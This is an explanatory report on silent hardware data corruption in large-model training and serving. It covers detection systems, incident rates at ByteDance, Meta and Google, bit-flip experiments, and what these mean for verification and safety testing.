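SDCHunter splits the groups into two halves and gives both halves the same data. With eight groups, group 1 does the same work as group 5, group 2 the same as group 6, and so on. SDCHunter hashes the numbers that pass from one stage of the model to the next and compares the hashes of each pair. If the hashes from groups 3 and 7 differ, one of those groups contains a faulty GPU, and a third group, made up of spare machines, can repeat the work to show which. The engineers remove the bad group and resume training from the last verified checkpoint. This takes fewer than 100 replayed steps, and training is running again within an hour.

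In a separate stage, SDCHunter searches for the individual GPU by replaying the problematic step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, this time hashing every intermediate result. The first mismatch identifies the operation that went wrong and the GPU that performed it. In one test, hashing after every operation increased the running time by 684 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for hashing only the data that GPUs exchange, so SDCHunter reserves the detailed comparison for a small group. Finally, the engineers replay the suspicious work many times on the GPU to confirm the fault. This offline stage also takes less than an hour.

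The method requires training to be exactly repeatable. ByteDance fixes the order of additions and of messages between GPUs in both the original run and the replay, because even a change in network layout or cluster size can alter the results. Zheng and colleagues found that this changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent and cut debugging time by 70 per cent. Providers sometimes still have good reasons not to make a run repeatable.

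The study reports coverage of 100 per cent for SDCHunter, compared with 30 per cent for the manufacturer's diagnostic tools. Coverage here is the share of confirmed faulty GPUs that a method detects, so a faulty GPU that nobody has confirmed cannot count as a miss. The scores of the competing methods, such as 17.5 and 37.5 per cent, fit a total of 40 GPUs, the same number that SDCHunter itself had found in production. If these were the GPUs in the comparison, SDCHunter could not have scored less than 100 per cent. In a more independent test, which used artificially inserted faults, its coverage was 91 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for monitoring the loss alone.

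SDCHunter also starts searching only when something looks wrong, such as a crash or a jump in the loss. Most incidents in the AEGIS study caused no visible failure, so many might never have prompted a search.

### One incident every eight days on 10,000 GPUs

The AEGIS results give a rate of silent corruption per GPU-hour:

35 million GPU-hours / 18 incidents ≈ 1.9 million GPU-hours per incident

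A cluster of 10,000 GPUs completes 1.9 million GPU-hours in about 194 hours, so it would have one incident roughly every eight days. A 100-day training run would have about 12.

The share of faulty devices is harder to calculate because the number of different GPUs that ran for those 35 million hours is uncertain. If the same 10,000 GPUs had done all the work, 13 faulty ones would be 1.3 per thousand, close to Meta's figure of one device in a thousand. If more GPUs were used, the share was lower.

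The true rate of incidents is probably higher than one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. AEGIS computed checksums for only some of the multiplications and did not cover every type of operation. Other checks found one more faulty GPU, whose error was outside the parts of the model that AEGIS monitored. Very small errors could stay within the tolerance, and a GPU that repeated its mistakes exactly could pass the fingerprint comparison. But the engineers regularly replayed whole training tasks and found no further discrepancies, which makes a very large undercount less likely.

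The rate also applies to an unusually well-screened cluster. ByteDance stress-tested the GPUs beforehand, then removed faulty ones as AEGIS found them. Of the 18 incidents, 13 fell in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. If each half covered the same number of GPU-hours, the average time between incidents on 10,000 GPUs grew from about six days to about 15. A company that did less screening should expect more frequent faults.

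Even a rough rate helps a verifier judge whether hardware faults could explain the mismatches it finds. If a 100-day run has 12 incidents, each affecting a short stretch of training, a verifier that replays a randomly chosen 1 per cent of the run should expect only about 0.12 mismatches from hardware. A provider who blamed faulty chips for five mismatches in such a sample would need to explain why its hardware was so much worse than ByteDance's. One bad GPU that stayed in use for weeks could be the reason, but the provider should then be able to identify it.

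### Silent faults in the Llama 3 and Gemini runs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on about 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 419 were unplanned, and Meta attributed six of them, or 1.4 per cent, to silent data corruption.

Later papers sometimes misstate these numbers. For example, Zheng and colleagues write that Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, but that is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance and software bugs. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, or roughly one hardware interruption every four hours.

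Meta's six silent faults in about 21 million GPU-hours amount to one per 3.5 million, a little over half of ByteDance's rate. But Meta counted only faults that interrupted the job, and most of ByteDance's did not. ByteDance's three visible failures amount to one per 12 million GPU-hours, so by that measure Meta's rate was higher. With only three and six cases to compare, the difference could easily be due to chance.

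Meta has since published figures from a larger job, on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 interruptions caused by numerical problems or silent corruption, 5.5 per cent of the total. The engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

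The paper also gives an overall rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the job must have run for about 74 days, which allows a rough comparison:

| Training jobs | Incidents counted | GPU-hours per incident | Interval on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, with AEGIS | 18 detected, 3 of them visible | 1.9 million | 8 days |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 6 interruptions | 3.5 million | 14 days |
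| Meta, 32,000-GPU job | 37 interruptions from 7 servers | about 1.5 million | 6 days |

The three rates are within a factor of about two and a half of each other, even though the companies counted different things. The last row also shows that a few bad machines can disrupt a job repeatedly, since each of the seven servers interrupted it about five times on average.

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, AI chips that it designs. In *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first of these models, the company expected silent corruption to affect training "every week or two". It searched for faulty chips by replaying calculations and testing idle machines. The report does not give the number of chips, so readers cannot calculate a rate per chip.

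By 2025 Google was checking for such faults during training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each chip to find the source of an error. On earlier runs, finding a faulty machine could take many hours, and engineers then had to redo many steps that might have been corrupted. The new system identified faulty chips within a few minutes.

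During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google repeated about 0.25 per cent of the steps, and 6 per cent of these repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or about one corrupted step in 6,700. Google did not publish the length of a step. Salpekar and colleagues report an average of about 20 seconds for normal steps in their own system. If Gemini's steps took as long, the run had a confirmed corruption about every day and a half. That is several times as often as Google expected in 2023. However, the newer system may also have detected faults that would previously have gone unnoticed, and one bad chip can corrupt several steps before it is removed.

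The other 94 per cent of the repeats showed no hardware corruption. An odd jump in the loss or gradient is therefore a reason to replay the step, but it is poor evidence of a hardware fault unless the replay gives a different result.

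## Experiments on what silent faults do to a model in training

In most of ByteDance's incidents, training continued with no apparent problem. To learn whether such a fault makes the finished model worse, researchers need to repeat the training without the fault, and companies rarely pay for a large run twice. Several groups have therefore made smaller comparisons, either by training on machines known to be faulty or by inserting errors on purpose.

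### Fifteen faulty servers, each paired with a healthy one

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 15 servers that had failed Amazon's stress tests because of silent faults. Some had passed at first and failed only after doing training work. The researchers trained the same model at the same time on a faulty server and a healthy one, using software that fixed the order of every operation. All the healthy servers gave identical results, so any difference between the two servers had to come from a fault.

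One wrong number changes every later calculation that depends on it. To separate new errors from inherited ones, the researchers made three kinds of comparison:

- **One calculation.** They compared the two servers after each block of the model, then overwrote the faulty server's results with the correct ones.
- **One training step.** They let errors run through a whole step, compared the gradients, then copied the healthy server's parameters to the faulty one.
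- **A whole run.** They corrected nothing.

12 of the 15 servers made errors in single calculations. The worst server got 2.9 per cent of its attention outputs wrong, while others erred less than once in a billion values. The errors often came in bursts, separated by long stretches of correct results. A few wrong values were trillions of times the correct value.

The effect on a whole step was much smaller. A gradient is a vector with one number for each parameter, so it has a length. Ma and colleagues divided the length of the error by the length of the correct gradient. The highest ratio on any server, at any step, was 5.1 per cent.

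The whole-run experiment trained a model of about eight billion parameters for 2,500 steps. The loss on every faulty server was nearly identical to that on the healthy one, but the parameters moved steadily away from the healthy server's. Server 13 made no errors until step 450, and then its parameters began to drift quickly.

Most servers drifted at similar rates, although some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault starts the drift and that training itself then increases it. The amount of drift is therefore a poor measure of how faulty the hardware was.

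The comparisons also affected the results. Server 14 rarely made errors when the researchers compared every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. The constant checking probably kept the chips less busy, so the detailed tests may understate the errors. However, each faulty server trained an entire model alone, which makes its errors more visible than they would be in a large cluster.

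### A third of the answers changed, but not the score

The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an existing language model, which means training it further for particular tasks. They used six sets of multiple-choice questions on each of the 15 servers, or 90 runs in all. In 28 of these runs, the model gave exactly the same test answers as the one from the healthy server. Most of the others scored about as well but answered some questions differently. These are some of the results for mathematics questions:

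| Where the model was fine-tuned | Correct answers | Answers that differ from the healthy server's |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy server | 37.22% | none |
| Healthy server, training data in another order | 38.83% | 56.75% |
| Faulty server 5 | 37.19% | 34.91% |
| Faulty server 3 | 34.47% | 41.84% |
| Faulty server 7 | 37.22% | none |

The model on server 5 changed a third of its answers with almost no effect on its score, because it got most of these questions wrong anyway and a change could simply replace one wrong answer with another. On an easier reading test, where the healthy server's model scored 91 per cent, most faulty servers changed about 5 per cent of the answers or fewer.

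Ma and colleagues write that the faults changed no more answers than reshuffling the training data did. Apart from two failed runs, their results support this for five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a set of school science questions, reshuffling changed 14.6 per cent of the answers. Six faulty servers changed more than that, one of them 21.5 per cent.

Both failed runs were on server 6, and both models ended with no correct answers. In one of the runs, the loss spiked near the end of training. Servers 4 and 7 had similar spikes on the same task, but earlier, and their models recovered and finished with normal scores.

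If a silent fault affected a fine-tuning job, a verifier who repeats the job on healthy hardware could thus get a model that has the same score but answers many questions differently. Different answers are therefore weak evidence of tampering, and a verifier can't rely on equal scores to show that two models are the same.

### Which flipped bits do the damage

Researchers can't choose where a real hardware fault occurs. For *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) at TU Berlin therefore inserted faults themselves. They trained models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. Their software flipped one bit of a number just before the GPU used it in a matrix multiplication, then restored the bit immediately afterwards.

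The numbers were in bfloat16, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. In a first test on the smallest model, flips in the sign or the fraction made no measurable difference to the loss. Only the five highest exponent bits mattered. When an exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, it multiplies the number by a factor that grows very quickly from one bit to the next:

| Exponent bit, counted from the lowest | Factor | Effect on training |
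|---|---|---|
| First to third | 2, 4, 16 | None measurable |
| Fourth | 256 | Higher loss |
| Fifth | 65,536 | Higher loss |
| Sixth | 4.3 billion | Invalid numbers (NaN) |
| Seventh and eighth | 10¹⁹ and more | Invalid numbers (NaN) |

The effect of a fault also depended on whether it occurred in the forward pass of a training step, in which the model makes its predictions, or the backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate the gradients. Nearly all the lasting increases in loss came from faults in the backward pass. Faults in the forward pass sometimes caused a brief spike in the loss or extreme attention scores, but training soon returned to normal. Faults in the backward pass could raise the overall size of the gradient from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and occasionally to infinity.

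### How one wrong gradient reaches every copy of the model

Suppose a training job averages the gradients from 1,000 copies of the model, and each copy should calculate a gradient of 0.00001 for a certain parameter. If the fifth exponent bit flips on one GPU, that copy's gradient becomes 0.655 and the average becomes about 0.00067, more than 60 times too large. By contrast, a 5 per cent error in one copy would change the average by only 0.005 per cent.

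Every copy then applies the same wrong average, so their parameters still match bit for bit and comparing them does not reveal the error. A check has to catch the error before the averaging or repeat the step.

Two common features of training limit the damage. One is gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit, usually 1:

clipped gradient = gradient × limit / length

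Clipping shrinks every entry of the gradient by the same factor, so one huge entry still dominates and the correct entries shrink to almost zero. If the gradient's length is infinite, the factor is zero and the step loses the work of every GPU. The model then moves only by momentum, the direction left over from earlier steps.

The other is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most large models use a version of Adam, which keeps a running average *m* of each parameter's gradient and another, *v*, of its square:

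change = learning rate × m / √v

With the settings used in Berlin, each new gradient *g* adds a tenth of its value to *m* and a thousandth of its square to *v*. After a huge spike, *m* is about 0.1*g* and √v is about 0.032*g*. Their ratio is about 3 however large the spike was, compared with about 1 for a steady gradient. But *m* takes several steps to fade, so the parameter keeps moving the wrong way, by a total of about 30 times the learning rate. Because *v* fades far more slowly, the parameter may then hardly respond to correct gradients for a long time. In one of the Berlin runs without clipping, a single bad gradient made *v* infinite, and training stopped making progress.

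Altenbernd and colleagues discuss the spread of errors from one machine to others but did not test it. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated a recurring fault on one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 complete training runs. Errors in the forward pass, or in the gradients that travel from layer to layer, did much more harm than errors placed directly in the gradients of the weights, which did little.

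Tyagi and colleagues explain that averaging dilutes errors in the weight gradients, while the other errors occur before the GPUs communicate and so are not diluted. This explanation seems incomplete, because an early error also has to pass through the average to reach the other copies of the model. A more likely reason is that an early error spreads through the layers and corrupts many gradients at once.

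### Repairing a fault by repeating the last step

The Berlin group also built software that repairs suspect training steps by computing them again. It flags a step if the size of the parameter changes jumps far more than it typically did early in training, and it is more sensitive if the gradient jumps at the same time.

To test this, they trained each model for 10,000 steps and inserted a fault about once every 100 steps, lasting one to five steps:

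| Model size | Final loss without faults | With faults | With faults and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the repair, the faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 of the 10,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. The monitoring slowed training by about 1 per cent.

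However, the test favoured the repair. The faults hit the most sensitive operations, where they are easiest to notice, and the researchers switched the faults off while the software repeated a step. A real recurring fault could occur again during the repeat.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Zhejiang University and Huawei, tested the same method against faults in other parts of the model, with less favourable results. The method kept training from breaking down when each fault corrupted 100,000 values, but it prevented only about 40 per cent of the rise in the final loss when each fault corrupted ten. It also slowed training by 11 to 12 per cent.

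### Why errors in queries and keys last

In the *TrainSDC* experiments, the most conspicuous errors were often not the most lasting ones. The clearest case is attention, where the model calculates a query for the current word, and a key and a value for each earlier word. Multiplying the query by a key gives that word's score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values.

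Suppose three earlier words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a faulty key raises the last score to 20, the third word gets practically all the weight. The output then comes from the wrong word, but its size is normal. A fault that multiplied one of the values by 65,536 would produce an extremely large output.

Xia and colleagues inserted faults into different parts of two small models and recorded both the largest change in the loss and the change that remained at the end. Faults in the values caused large jumps that soon faded, because the model rescales oversized numbers and later steps undo the damage. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at the time but left the largest difference at the end. The researchers attribute this lasting difference to the model learning from the misdirected attention, which affects its later updates,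 but the experiments support this explanation less firmly than they support the pattern itself.

This seems to conflict with the Berlin finding that faults in the forward pass do little lasting harm. But the Zhejiang group could measure smaller effects, because the final losses of its fault-free runs were within 0.0005 of each other, compared with a variation of about 0.006 in Berlin.

### Why the exponent decides what happens to a gradient

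In the backward pass, a fault's location mattered much less. Xia and colleagues found that the damage depended mainly on the exponent of the corrupted gradient, because flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges a number, while the reverse shrinks it. Gradients tend to be tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0.

Bfloat16 adds 127 to a number's exponent before storing it, so a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, has a stored exponent of 107, or 01101011 in binary. If the fifth bit from the right flips from 0 to 1, the gradient becomes 0.0625.

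TrainSDC, the protection system that the group built, multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same amount. The stored exponent becomes 122, or 01111010. The fifth bit is now 1, so the same flip shrinks the gradient almost to nothing, and the model loses only one small contribution. Before updating the parameters, the software divides the gradients by 2¹⁵, which returns correct ones to their original values. In this example, the highest exponent bit is 0 before and after scaling, so the method gives no protection if that bit flips.

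TrainSDC also calculates all queries and keys twice and compares fingerprints of the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it checks whether values grow unusually fast on one GPU compared with the others. If a check fails, it repeats the step.

The protection slowed training by 1.65 per cent on a Llama model with a billion parameters and by 6.76 per cent on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Both models went through 813 faults in about as many steps. With ten corrupted values per fault and no protection, the final weights differed by 0.69 per cent from those of a fault-free run, and the models trained with and without faults agreed on the most likely next token (a word or part of one) about 94 per cent of the time. With protection, the weights differed by less than 0.03 per cent and agreement rose to 99.1 per cent. With 100,000 corrupted values, unprotected training broke down, but protected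 training finished close to normal.

As in Berlin, the repeated steps were free of faults. TrainSDC also assumes that faults are transient, and a recurring fault that produced the same wrong key twice would pass the comparison.

### Does training heal itself?

Many engineers expect training to recover from occasional errors, since each step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss from wherever the last step left them. The experiments largely support this for the loss. In the Berlin experiments, a fault at every step raised the final loss from 4.30 to 7.38. A fault in one step in ten raised it to 4.77, one in a hundred raised it to 4.33, and one in a thousand left it at 4.30. Google confirmed an even lower rate during the Gemini 2.5 run, about one corrupted step in 6,700.

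*LLM-PRISM* reports similar results. It measured perplexity, which is calculated from the loss and is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. Depending on the number format, 57 to 76 per cent of runs finished within 1 per cent of the normal perplexity. Faults in up to 1 per cent of training steps had no measurable effect.

In a cruder test, Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance changed 10 per cent of the values in a training run by 1 or 10 per cent. The loss at first differed from an unaltered run's by less than 5 per cent, and the difference became harder to see over the next several thousand steps. On GPUs with real faults, they found that wrong values appeared well before the loss changed. A normal loss therefore does not mean that a checkpoint is free of corruption.

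In the *LLM-PRISM* runs, the weights kept moving away from those of the fault-free model once the faults began, although the distance stayed close to zero when faults were rare. Amazon's real faults had the same effect. A run's loss can recover completely even though its final weights are different, so a verifier who repeats the run on healthy chips will not get the same model. If the verifier starts from a checkpoint saved after the fault, that part of the run should replay exactly, because the checkpoint already contains the corruption.

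The loss does not always recover. In runs that used the 16-bit format FP16 and had a fault in every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as the normal 28.54, but the worst 5 per cent of runs ended at 192 or more. Faults early in the *LLM-PRISM* runs did more harm than later ones, but a spike on Amazon's server 6 ruined a model because it came too late in training for the model to recover.

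A single invalid number, such as a NaN, can spoil the averaged gradient for the whole cluster. Training software commonly skips a step when the loss is invalid. Tyagi and colleagues found that skipping these steps saved many runs, but some still finished with a much worse model because their errors never became invalid numbers.

The number format also affects how visible the damage is. On the smaller of the two models, 42 per cent of runs in an 8-bit format crashed and only 0.5 per cent finished with a changed perplexity. In FP16, 17 per cent crashed and 11 per cent finished with a changed perplexity.

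### Whether the models learned to behave differently

The Berlin and ByteDance experiments measured nothing closer to behaviour than loss and weights, which reveal little about what a model has learned to do. The Zhejiang group measured agreement on the next token, and Amazon compared test answers. Tyagi and colleagues gave some of their models two language tests, one on missing words in children's books and one on what a pronoun refers to. Models with nearly normal perplexity still scored lower than the fault-free ones.

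None of these studies tested whether faults change a model's conduct, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or deceives its users. There is little reason to expect a consistent shift, because accidental faults aren't designed to produce any particular behavior and, in most of Amazon's tests, they changed fewer answers than reshuffling the data did.

Inserted faults may also differ from real ones. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Fewer than 40 per cent of the bit-flip cases involved a single bit, and the wrong values tended to appear at regular intervals in memory. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit at a time, and Xia and colleagues flipped four random bits in randomly chosen values. The *LLM-PRISM* faults came from similar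 simulations of an NVIDIA H100, so they are more realistic, but the researchers still gave single-bit flips extra weight. Only 1 per cent of the silent errors in Tung and colleagues' simulations were NaN or infinity, so a check for invalid numbers would miss nearly all of them when they first occur.

The experiments that inserted bit flips used models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, trained on no more than 16 GPUs. In a cluster of thousands of GPUs, averaging would dilute a small error much further, but one infinite gradient would waste far more work, so the small experiments could either overstate or understate the harm at that scale.

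## Silent faults in models that are serving users

After training, a company copies the finished model onto many servers, which answer users' requests. Unlike a fault in training, which ends up in the weights that every user shares, a fault in serving affects only the answers that the faulty device helps to produce. Nobody normally calculates those answers a second time.

### How one wrong number reaches the text

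A language model writes one token at a time. It first processes the whole prompt and stores the keys and values from its attention layers in memory, in the KV cache. Then it scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and does the same for the next token. The cache lets it do this without processing the earlier text again.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model scores "Canberra" at 9.0 and "Sydney" at 7.5. If the software always picks the highest score, a fault that adds 1 to the score for "Sydney" has no effect, but a fault that adds 2 makes the model write "Sydney". That word is now part of the text that the model continues, so the rest of the answer can be wrong even if the hardware works perfectly from then on. For example, the next sentence may well describe Sydney's harbour.

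Many errors fade before they reach the scores, because the model repeatedly rescales its numbers between layers. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested this by inserting faults into one layer after another. Accuracy suffered most when the fault was in the last three or four layers, where few layers remain to dampen the error.

The effect of a fault also depends on where in the text it occurs. The same researchers took one maths problem and inserted 100 faults at every fourth token of the answer. At most positions nearly all the final answers stayed correct, but at two positions up to 10 per cent became wrong. They suspect that tokens such as the numbers in a calculation are more sensitive, since changing a word like "the" rarely changes the conclusion.

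### What happens when researchers flip bits in a working model

*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers inserted more than 13 million faults, one per answer, into models such as Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B. Some faults flipped one or two bits in a number the model had just calculated. Others flipped two bits in a stored weight, because ECC would have repaired a single flipped bit.

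Scores on the test questions fell by 2.28 per cent on average. The largest fall was 13.09 per cent, when Qwen answered school maths problems with a corrupted weight. A bad weight does more damage than a bad calculation because the model reuses the weight for every token. The researchers restored the weight after each answer, but on a real server it would stay wrong until someone reloaded the model.

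Most of the wrong maths answers were fluent text with a mistake in it, and a minority were repetitive or meaningless. In one wrong answer, a plus sign in the second step became a minus, and the model carried the wrong result through to the end. But written reasoning also gave the model a chance to recover. When calculation faults occurred during the reasoning steps, the final scores barely changed.

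Huang and colleagues flipped one bit per trial in three models with up to 8.5 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and by at most 5.01 on tasks that require a longer answer. Calculation faults harmed multiple-choice answers most when they occurred while the model was producing its first token, which in these tests was usually the answer.

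They therefore propose calculating the first token twice and comparing the two. This caught 82 per cent of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by about 3 per cent. The faults in their tests each occurred only once, so the results do not cover chips that repeat an error.

These two groups changed the numbers inside the model, so their results do not cover faults elsewhere in the computation. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), Chai, Liu and colleagues flipped bits in randomly chosen GPU instructions while six small models were running. With one flip, 78 per cent of the runs gave the normal output. Most of the others crashed, because many GPU instructions calculate memory addresses and a wrong address usually stops the program. In a separate series of 18,000 runs, the group found 200 silent errors, or about one in 90 runs, even though it counted a single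 changed token as an error.

### One bad bit in a shared cache

A fault can also affect many users at once if it corrupts a calculation that their requests share. Requests to a chatbot often begin with the same text, such as the company's standing instructions to the model. The widely used serving program vLLM calculates the keys and values for this text once and reuses them for every request that begins with it.

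Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped one bit in such a shared copy while the model Qwen3-8B answered between 2 and 32 requests at a time. They repeated this 2,400 times:

| Effect of one flipped bit | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No answer changed | 325 | 13.5% |
| Some answers changed | 1,797 | 74.9% |
| All answers changed but stayed readable | 102 | 4.3% |
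| All answers became incoherent or repetitive | 176 | 7.3% |

Overall, about 45 per cent of the answers changed. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction alters a number by less than 1 per cent, but it still changed 20 per cent of the answers. The changes were often small. In one answer about how to label a picture of an atom, the example "Helium" became "Oxygen", and a reader would have no reason to suspect a fault.

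The damage also lasted. After a flip, the researchers sent 100 more requests one after another, and the responses to the last ones were as likely to change as the responses to the first. Requests with a different opening were unaffected.

Huang and colleagues also flipped bits in the cache, but they counted only wrong choices on a multiple-choice science test, whereas these results count any change in wording. Accuracy on that test fell by less than one percentage point, so the damage looks far smaller. As with the models that Amazon fine-tuned on faulty servers, a score can stay almost the same while many of the answers change.

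On a server GPU, ECC would repair most single-bit flips in the cache, but not values that a faulty chip had calculated wrongly. Yamamoto and Matsuura's remedy stores a hash of each cached block and checks it before every reuse. In a test, it caught all 120 flips with no measurable slowdown. But it also misses wrongly calculated values, because the software takes the hash after the calculation and the hash therefore matches the wrong value.

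All four studies inserted faults that resemble those caused by a stray particle more than those caused by a defective chip. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, defects in a GPU's circuits set about half of the corrupted values to zero, and a defect in the control circuits often corrupted between 20 and 75 per cent of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks. A defective chip also makes errors repeatedly. When Chai and colleagues inserted eight flips into a run instead of one, the share of runs that crashed or gave a different output rose from 22 to 86 per cent. The single-flip results may therefore understate the effect of a recurring fault.

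### Why Meta finds these faults hard to trace

Serving has no shared signal like the loss in training. Each request goes to one group of devices, and the next may go to another. A user who gets a wrong answer usually has no correct answer to compare it with.

Meta writes in its 2025 account that a silent fault in serving can affect thousands of people because models run at such a large scale. Automatic monitors can catch large errors, but to trace a small one, engineers have to record detailed data at each stage of the calculation, which takes a lot of resources. The company describes investigations that involve hundreds of engineers and take computing capacity away from users. Until the engineers find the faulty machine, they can't safely use the cluster, because the fault may corrupt more answers.

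Meta also warns that such faults can bypass privacy and integrity policies. Software enforces these policies with calculations, which a faulty chip can get wrong. Suppose a filter blocks every post with a risk score above 0.9. If a fault turns a score of 0.95 into 0.12, the post goes through and the log shows it as harmless. Meta does not describe a case in which a fault did this.

One of Meta's countermeasures is to record the normal output range of each neuron, a small calculating unit in the model, and check for outputs outside that range while the model runs. Because this takes a lot of computation, Meta suggests checking only a sample of requests. A fault that changes "Helium" to "Oxygen" in the model's response might still leave every neuron's output within its normal range.

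### Six weeks of degraded answers at Anthropic

The best public record of wrong output going unnoticed in a large AI service comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Software and configuration errors caused the wrong output, not defective chips. The case is still relevant because a silent hardware fault would have had to get past the same tests and monitoring.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping problems:

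| What went wrong | Claude models | When |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fixed between 4 and 16 September on most platforms |
| A wrong setting sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from the choice | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Late August to 12 September |

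The routing error at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how the system distributed its load made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others saw nothing wrong, a pattern much like the one a single defective machine could produce.

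The wrong setting had stranger effects, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. Such symptoms are not enough to identify the cause, because a DeepSeek model also sometimes switched from English to Chinese when Huang and colleagues inserted bit flips into it.

The compiler bug was the hardest to find. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the chip, and this one mishandled a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had debugging tools on. Similarly, when ByteDance's engineers added monitoring to defective GPUs, the error rates fell. So an error that disappears under observation can come from either hardware or software.

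Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's page of public notices about the incident, the company announced on 12 September that it had found the causes. This was more than five weeks after the routing error began.

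Anthropic was already running benchmarks and safety evaluations and testing new versions on small groups first. It gives several reasons why these checks did not reveal the problems. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the test scores did not reflect what users were seeing. The scores also varied a lot from run to run, which made small drops hard to notice. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each bug caused different symptoms on different types of hardware.

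The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and plans to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. A test on a separate, correctly configured server could not have detected the routing error, because the test questions would not have passed through the faulty routing.

Silent software errors are also common elsewhere. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 real bugs from vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, all of which made answers worse without raising an error. Its tool compares the intermediate results of the suspect program with those of a trusted one and looks for the first component where they diverge, much as SDCHunter does for GPUs. It identified the right component on the first attempt in 80 per cent of cases and found four previously unreported bugs.

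### What a passed safety test covers

Before a company releases a model, it or an outside evaluator tests how the model behaves, for example whether it refuses dangerous requests. The test covers specific weights running under specific software on the testers' machines. People usually treat the result as a property of the model, even though users' answers will come from other machines.

A served model can differ greatly from a reference version even without faulty hardware. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that serve Kimi K2, a model with public weights. Some services were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference version, by a rough measure of how the model used software tools.

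For hardware faults, the argument is mainly about sampling. If one device in a thousand is faulty, the figure that Meta gives, the chance that a test on 64 devices includes no faulty one is:

0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 0.94

In 94 cases out of 100, the test would not show how the model behaves on faulty hardware. A large service would almost certainly include some faulty devices, but the testers would need about 3,000 devices for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

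A test that includes a faulty device would often still miss the fault. Suppose the testers spread 10,000 questions evenly over 64 devices, each running its own copy of the model, and a fault makes one device get one answer in 100 wrong. That device handles about 156 questions, so the fault changes one or two answers, too few to notice in the overall score.

Large models need several devices for each copy, which exposes more users to each fault. With eight devices per copy, 0.8 per cent of copies would include a faulty device. By coincidence, Anthropic's routing error affected the same share of Sonnet 4 requests in the weeks when the company could not tell the complaints from ordinary feedback.

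Most silent faults may have no effect on a model's answers. If a faulty device changes one answer in 100, and 0.8 per cent of answers come from copies of the model running on such devices, then hardware faults change about one answer in 12,500. This rate hardly matters for a claim about average behaviour, such as that a model refuses 98 per cent of dangerous requests. It matters more for a claim that a model practically never does something, because a service that gives 100 million answers a day would still give about 8,000 altered ones.

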